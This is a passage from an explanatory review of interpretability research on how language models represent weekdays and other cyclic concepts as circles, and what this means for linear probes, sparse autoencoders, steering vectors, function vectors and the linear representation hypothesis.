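As the preference became more even, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring. They stayed close to the direction of one of the two days instead of moving around the arc between them. For pairs of days two apart, the average radius fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle from the nearer day stayed at about a fifth of a day. Five other sets of wordings, including odds and percentages, gave the same pattern.

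Averages can hide this pattern. If half of the activations lie near Monday and half near Wednesday, their average lies close to Tuesday's direction, even though no single activation is there. The researchers therefore analysed the two groups separately. They could do this for days two or three apart, but the groups for neighbouring days overlapped too much to separate cleanly, so the evidence is weakest for pairs such as Monday and Tuesday.

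Wurgaft and colleagues also found that a separate direction represents uncertainty. In the larger Llama 3.1 70B, they grouped weekday questions by the size of the step, from 1–5 days up to 16–20 days. The model was less certain of its answers for larger steps. Each group formed its own circle, and together the circles formed a shape like a curved cylinder. Moving around a circle changed the day, and moving between circles changed the model's certainty. In both studies, the angle represents the day and another dimension represents the model's certainty.

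### Context moves all seven days together

The arcs between days could represent things other than clock time and doubt, so Gupta and colleagues also searched the 49,678 excerpts of ordinary web text described earlier. They fitted the plane of the ring to about a third of these excerpts and studied the other 32,799.

Many activations lay between the average positions of two days. The preceding text might have moved them along the ring towards a neighbouring day, or shifted the whole ring sideways.

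The researchers told these apart by putting all seven days into each excerpt and subtracting the average of the seven activations. To see why this works, suppose that the activation for day d after text t is

h(d, t) = p(d) + s(t),

where p depends only on the day and s only on the text. The average over the seven days is then p̄ + s(t), where p̄ is the average of the seven day positions. Subtracting it leaves p(d) − p̄, which no longer depends on the text.

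This sum was a good approximation. The subtraction removed about 87% of the squared spread for a single day, whereas it would have removed only about 14% if the text had moved each day independently. The remaining points formed seven clusters, one for each day. The distance from a day to the midpoint between it and a neighbouring day was about twice the remaining spread.

Changing the context is therefore close to adding an offset. For example, "Monday" has one activation at the end of a list of business hours and another at the end of a news report. The difference between them is roughly the same as for "Thursday" in the same two texts, so the four activations form an approximate parallelogram. The fit is not exact because some texts also changed the size of the ring.

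Within any one text, moving from one day to the next is instead close to a rotation of about 51 degrees around that text's own centre. Karkada and colleagues predicted the same combination of fixed vectors and rotations for word vectors.

The test on these excerpts would miss any intermediate state that the model forms only after reading both words of a phrase like "Monday night". These models compute each activation only from the text up to and including that token, so the activation for "Monday" cannot reflect the word "night".

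### Weighing the two accounts

Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the model would already have computed the answer. Gupta and colleagues reply that so few layers remain after that point to reshape a change that moving the activation gradually also changes the scores for each day gradually. Somewhere along the way, the model gives Monday and Tuesday similar probabilities, even if it never produces the activation at that point by itself. Smooth outputs at layer 28 are therefore weak evidence that the model represents anything between the two days.

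Steps from an early layer also occur outside weekdays. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, took pairs of texts that differed only in their last token and moved gradually from one activation to the other in GPT-2 Large. For some pairs, the output stayed almost constant, changed suddenly and then stayed almost constant again. The flat stretches became flatter with more layers between the change and the measurement, and disappeared when the researchers held the MLP outputs fixed.

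Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, had already found that such regions form during training and have sharper boundaries in larger models, so any seven words might produce seven steps. The steps still show that the later layers treat most positions on the ring as one day or another, which makes it hard for them to use finer differences in angle. Some of the pairs in GPT-2 Large gave a steady change with no flat stretches, so steps are not inevitable.

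Low sensitivity is also an imperfect sign that an activation is natural, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured how far they had to push an activation before the later layers responded strongly. In six models, including Llama-3.1-8B, the distance required depended on the direction of the push. A mixture of two meaningful directions, such as wealth and gender, needed a larger push than either direction alone. High sensitivity can therefore mean that a direction carries information rather than that the activation is unnatural. This cannot fully explain the ring results, because the comparison between days and arcs used movement along the ring in both places.

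Both studies also depend on the fitted curve, since a spline is only one way to connect seven averages. Gupta and colleagues used the same construction as Wurgaft and colleagues so that their results would apply to it, but they concede that another curve might cross less sensitive regions. The search that started from the outputs partly addresses this concern at layer 28, but neither study ran such a search at layer 2.

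Finally, weekdays are themselves discrete. Modell and colleagues assume that a concept and its representation have the same basic form, so their theory predicts seven clusters for the names of the days and a curve for a continuous concept. The year is a better test of continuity because its 365 dates fill the gaps between the twelve months, and those dates formed a loop in the OpenAI embedding model. Gupta and colleagues tested only weekdays and suggest testing colour next.

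For weekdays, the evidence favours seven separate states, most clearly at the day's own token in Llama-3.1-8B. It is inconclusive for months and for concepts with many closely spaced values.

### Why seven separate points still rule out an offset

Dai's proof uses only the seven day vectors, so it applies whether the days are seven separate states or points on a continuous circle. The rotation that replaces the offset also needs only seven positions.

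The steps raise the possibility that the later layers treat a whole region as "Tuesday". If they do, an offset only has to land somewhere in that region, not exactly on Tuesday's average.

A single offset still cannot do this for every day. Suppose that the seven days lie evenly on a circle centred at (0, 0), that they follow one another anticlockwise, and that their regions are sectors meeting at the centre. Adding r = (r₁, r₂) to a day at v = (v₁, v₂) turns it anticlockwise only if

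v₁r₂ − v₂r₁ > 0.

The seven positions add up to zero, so this expression also adds up to zero over the seven days. It therefore cannot be positive for every day, so no offset moves all seven days forwards. The days that an offset moves forwards all lie on one side of a line through the centre. At most four of the seven days can lie on one side, so one offset can give the right next day for at most four days.

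## What circles mean for methods that look for single directions

Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors rely on directions, as vector offsets do, but they use them for different purposes, so a circle affects them in different ways.

### Reading the day along one direction

A linear probe with one output gives each activation h the score w·h + b, where w is a direction and b a constant. Suppose the days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, w points at Monday, and b is zero. Monday then scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday −0.22, and Thursday and Friday −0.90. The score depends on how far a day is from Monday, but not on whether it comes before or after. Turning w 10 degrees towards Tuesday breaks the ties, but the days then rank Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday, which is not their order in the week.

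No direction can give every day a higher score than the day before, however many dimensions the space has, because the seven changes in score around the week add up to zero. Within the plane of the circle, the score can rise on at most four consecutive days.

Many questions need only one direction, though. A threshold between 0.62 and 1 on the Monday probe picks out only Monday. The same works for every other day, so identifying the day is still a linear task, and seven directions are enough for it. One direction can also separate the weekend from the working week, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours on the circle. But no single direction in the plane can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days, because no straight line divides the circle that way.

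A probe runs into trouble when its target is the day's number, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. If it can use only the plane of the circle, the best linear fit explains 66% of the variation and gives these values:

| Day | Correct number | Best linear fit in the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 2.0 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.8 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 1.2 |
| Thursday | 3 | 3.0 |
| Friday | 4 | 4.8 |
| Saturday | 5 | 5.2 |
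| Sunday | 6 | 4.0 |

Monday and Sunday are close together because they are neighbours on the circle. But a probe with access to the whole activation can also use the two smaller weekday planes described earlier. Adding the second plane brings the fit to 87%, and adding the third makes it perfect. Accurate predictions of the day's number are therefore no evidence that the model stores the days along a line. A better target for the probe is the cosine and sine of the day's angle, which takes two directions.

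*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap between the information a probe can read and how the model arranges that information. In three models from the Gemma and Qwen families, the size of a number took up four or five principal components, and the plots showed no clear order. Linear probes could still partly read the size, explaining 54% to 69% of the variation on new examples at their best layers. They explained more than 93% on the training examples, so much of the apparent fit there came from the probes' flexibility.

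### Learning the target as well as the direction

A researcher who doesn't know the shape in advance may not know which targets to try. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, proposed a probe that learns them. (Modell also led the 2025 work on bends in Mistral's calendar loops.) Let z be the value of a concept, such as a date, and x the activation. The probe looks for a function f and a direction w that minimise

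Σ(f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)²,

plus penalties on jagged functions and large weights. The function must have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, since otherwise f = 0 would fit perfectly. The probe then looks for another function, uncorrelated with those it has already found, and continues until it has as many as the researcher wants.

A further regression finds the vector u that goes with each function. Together they give the curve

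φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + ….

One function is enough for a concept whose values are evenly spaced along a straight line. If the values are evenly spaced around a flat circle, the probe should find two functions, a sine wave and a cosine wave.

Modell did not test weekdays or months. One experiment used Llama 2 7B and 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The easiest function to read was almost exactly the release year, which a standard probe would also have found. But several other functions were also readable, and rotating the first five produced a separate function for each of several decades. For places in the United States, many functions picked out individual states, and the best of them was easier to read than latitude or longitude.

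To test whether the model uses the curve, Modell added φ(z) for a chosen year to the activation at the end of a title and asked the model when the work came out. In the early and middle layers, this made the model more likely to answer within two years of the chosen year. The effect fell sharply after layer 15 and varied a lot with the year chosen. The added vector was 100 times its fitted size, so the test pushed activations far outside their usual range.

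The method needs many examples relative to the number of dimensions, possibly tens of thousands for a large model. For weekdays, this would mean collecting many different texts that contain the same seven names. For smaller datasets, Modell recommends first using PCA to reduce the dimensionality of the activations.

### Autoencoders on artificial circles

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a circle by combining several dictionary vectors, but then no single vector represents the circle. In tests by Engels and colleagues on artificial circles, the vectors depended on the size of the dictionary.

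With only two dictionary vectors, the autoencoder also learned a constant vector. Sums of positive multiples of two vectors fill only a wedge of the plane, and the constant shifted the wedge to cover the circle. With ten, the vectors spread out around the circle and the constant was close to zero.

Engels and colleagues point out that the choice of these ten directions is arbitrary. Rotating an evenly spaced set by any angle would give an equally good dictionary, so two training runs can produce different but equally valid vectors. They then trained an autoencoder with 64 vectors on two circles in separate planes. Almost every active vector lay in one of the two planes, and grouping the vectors by angle recovered both circles almost exactly.

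Seven tight clusters are less ambiguous than a continuous circle, because the sparsest dictionary has one vector for each day. Those vectors would be easy to label, but a researcher would have to compare them with one another to find the calendar order.

### Autoencoders on a language model

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied the same problem in Llama-3.1-8B. A manifold here is a smooth shape such as a curve, loop or surface. They distinguish three ways in which an autoencoder can represent one:

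- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of dictionary vectors spans the whole shape. For a flat circle centred at zero, two are enough.
- **Shattering:** different vectors cover different parts of the shape, and few are active together.
- **Dilution:** many overlapping vectors are active at each point, and no small group accounts for the shape.

They prove that capture is possible under certain conditions. For a shape in k dimensions, one condition is that the absolute value of the cosine between any two dictionary vectors stays below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle the limit is 1/3, so the vectors must be at least about 70 degrees apart. The toy example has ten vectors evenly spaced around a circle. Neighboring vectors are only 36 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.81, so the guarantee does not cover this dictionary.

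Bhalla and colleagues made artificial data by mixing circles, spheres and other known shapes, four at a time. Autoencoders captured the shapes best when they could use about four dictionary vectors per input. The shapes shattered when the autoencoders could use fewer vectors, and became diluted when they could use many more.

They then trained five types of autoencoder on activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. None of the types captured shapes compactly. Reconstructions of a shape kept improving as the researchers added dictionary vectors well beyond the number of dimensions the shape occupies. Some vectors for years responded to years with the same last digit, and others responded to a decade. Individual vectors were selective for individual weekdays. These vectors divided the space into sectors around the centre in one type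 of autoencoder, and into regions with straight boundaries in another.

The circle is therefore still present in the reconstructed activations, but it is hard to see from one dictionary vector at a time. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that researchers should interpret groups of vectors together. To test ways of forming those groups, they took the three most relevant vectors each for weekdays, colours and temperature, and compared five measures of similarity. Cosine similarity, the usual measure and the one Engels and colleagues had used in their search, did not separate the three groups clearly. Measures based on which vectors are active together separated them better.

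One of these measures comes from the Ising model, which physicists use to describe interacting magnets. Let sᵢ be +1 if dictionary vector i is active and −1 if it is not. The model assigns a set of active and inactive vectors a probability proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

Each h accounts for how often one vector is active, and each J measures the direct link between two vectors. Vectors that together span a shape have positive links. A "Monday" vector and a "Tuesday" vector that are almost never active together have a strongly negative link, which also shows that they belong in the same group. Grouping vectors by strong links of either sign recovered temperature, colour and political leaning, and revealed an unexpected shape related to uncertainty in scientific measurements.

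The comparison of measures involved only nine dictionary vectors, and cosine similarity did find the weekday circle in both GPT-2 and Mistral. A search that relies on it may still miss other shapes. Bhalla and colleagues call their method "a workaround, not a solution", and argue for new tools that look for whole shapes from the start.

### Steering to a day and steering by a step

A steering vector can make the model treat any day as Tuesday. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle, adding a vector that points from the center toward Tuesday and is 2.3 times as long as the radius moves all seven days to positions closer in angle to Tuesday than to any other day. This works because the target is the same for every start day.

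A push of only one radius, in the direction from the centre to Tuesday, moves Monday to an angle halfway between the two days and 1.8 radii from the centre. The larger push gives the correct angle but puts the points 1.5 to 3.3 radii from the centre. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this kind of displacement helps explain why steering with a single autoencoder feature is often unreliable. Moving along a fitted curve avoids the displacement.

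If the researcher knows the start day, adding the difference between the average representations of the target day and the start day gives the right angle and radius, but this vector is different for each pair of days. "Move one day forward" specifies neither day, and no single offset does this for every start day.

### Vectors that select a task

Function vectors look like a counterexample. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that adding one vector to an activation can make a model give the opposite of a word, translate it or name a country's capital. Their tasks also included "next item" and "previous item", with weekdays among the items. They obtained the vectors as follows:

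1. Give the model several example pairs, such as words and their opposites, followed by a new word.
2. Record the average output of each attention head at the last token over many such prompts.
3. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer show the task. Put the averages back one head at a time, and measure how much each raises the probability of the right answer.
4. Add together the averages for the heads that help most across all tasks. GPT-J needed only ten heads.

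They then added the resulting vector about a third of the way through the model, at the last token of prompts with no examples. Over six tasks, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the models answered correctly when given ten examples.

The antonym vector alone produced the right answer for about 48% of words in GPT-J. Antonyms form a loop of length two, so Dai's theorem rules out an offset for them, as it does for "the day after". Todd and colleagues resolve the apparent conflict by arguing that a function vector "does not directly perform a task" but triggers a procedure in the later layers.

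The difference is easy to write down. If x is the activation for a day, the parallelogram model requires

x + r = next(x).

A function vector v requires only

F(x + v) = next(x),

where F stands for all the layers that follow. F can be non-linear, so the theorem does not apply to it. For example, suppose the later layers measure the strength s of the function vector and compute

(1 − s)x + sRx,

where R is the rotation by one day. With s = 0 the day stays the same, and with s = 1 every day moves to the next, including Sunday to Monday. The vector v is the same for all seven days, but R moves the day. In the parallelogram model, adding r twice would mean "two days after", whereas adding v twice has no such meaning here.

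This formula is only an illustration. The later layers could also use a stored table or a successor head, and the success of a function vector does not show which of these they use.

The evidence that the vector acts as a trigger is mainly that its effect dropped sharply when Todd and colleagues added it in late layers, where little computation remains. If the vector were itself the step from a word to its answer, adding it just before the output should work well. They also tried to rebuild each vector from the words the model would predict from it directly. In GPT-J, the antonym vector rebuilt from the top 100 words gave the right answer for 4.8% of words, a tenth of the original vector's score. The vector therefore contains more than a preference for certain answers.

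Offsets can still work between tasks. Todd and colleagues combined vectors for tasks on lists of words:

last item's capital ≈ last item + first item's capital − first item.

With the combined vector, GPT-J gave the capital of the last country in a list 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it was given ten examples instead. Choosing an item and converting it are separate attributes of this task, just as royalty and gender are separate attributes of "queen". With vectors combined by the same arithmetic, the model gave the last item's antonym only 7% of the time and its French translation 6% of the time, so not all tasks combine this way.

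Some relations may be real vector offsets inside the model. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) describes vectors in GPT-2 Medium that capitalize a word or put it in the past tense. The researchers took such a vector from the output of one feed-forward layer (an MLP) and replaced that layer's output for a different word, in an unrelated text, with it. The new word changed in the same way. Neither relation loops, so these results are compatible with Dai's theorem.

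### What counts as linear

Engels and colleagues first published their paper as *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. After discussions with Chris Olah of Anthropic, Jake Mendel and others, they changed "Linear" to "One-Dimensionally Linear".

Olah explains the distinction in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). An earlier definition by Olah and colleagues combined the claims that every feature has one dimension and that features behave linearly. Olah now uses "linear" only for the second claim, which requires that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature up makes it more intense.

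A circle can meet both requirements because a position on it can be added to vectors for other properties and scaled along a ray from the centre, as in the widening rings in GPT-2. Olah expects most interpretability methods to need little change if features have several dimensions. If features did not add and scale, researchers would have to reconsider much more, including how to interpret a model's weights.

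Olah also argues that a probe for one fixed property still finds a direction, because each point on the circle has its own ray. The circle is then like a continuous family of one-dimensional features, none of which is special. This explains why a probe for Monday works, but the argument fails for some sets of days, such as Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

Circular representations are consistent with the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds only that models represent some features as directions. The strong form, which holds that they represent all features this way, fails if "day of the week" counts as one feature, because no single direction can represent the whole cycle. A defender of the strong form could reply that each day is a separate feature with its own direction, and that the seven directions happen to lie around a circle.

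Prieto and colleagues give an example of this alternative. In their word lists, each month is a separate feature that is either present or absent. Each month has its own direction, and the twelve directions still form a circle. Several months can be present at once, and when all twelve are present, their effects on the score for "Christmas" cancel out. A circle in a plot is therefore not enough to refute the strong form.

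Olah suggests using continuity to decide whether a circle is one feature with several dimensions or a collection of separate features. If "midnight on Tuesday" lay between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would favour the first. By this test the weekdays are a weak example, because Gupta and colleagues found seven separate states and little use of the positions between them. The strict definition used by Engels and colleagues gives a similar result, because it would count seven exact points in a plane as a mixture. The 365 dates of the year are a stronger example.

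A stricter version of the hypothesis also considers what features do. In a comment under the online essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, its writer defines a feature as a direction with a specific function in the model. By this definition, a mechanism that is hard to describe in terms of such directions would count against the hypothesis. The writer adds that a vaguer definition of "feature" could rescue the hypothesis, and calls this "a common move". For calendar questions, the relevant evidence would be how the later layers use the circle. Seven separate read-outs could explain much of what researchers have observed so far.

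### Whether such features are rare

Single directions could remain a good approximation if circles are rare. Engels and colleagues found little beyond calendar terms in their search, which supports this view.

Engels and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect few multidimensional features. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with the space's dimension. They prove that the number of nearly perpendicular planes, or larger subspaces, also grows exponentially, but the exponent in their lower bound shrinks with the square of the subspace's dimension. Features with more dimensions may therefore take up much more room, so the researchers suggest that models use them only where necessary. The extra room needed could be much smaller, because the calculation assumes that every feature has the maximum number of dimensions, and the upper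 bound on how many subspaces fit is far above the lower bound.

More recent work has found curved or multidimensional representations of colour, temperature, age, location and the size of numbers. In most cases, the researchers chose a quantity with a known order or geometry and then looked for its shape. These studies show that weekdays and months are not the only concepts represented this way, but we can't use them to estimate what share of a model's features have more than one dimension. An unsupervised search could estimate this share if it did not miss shapes whose dictionary vectors point in different directions.
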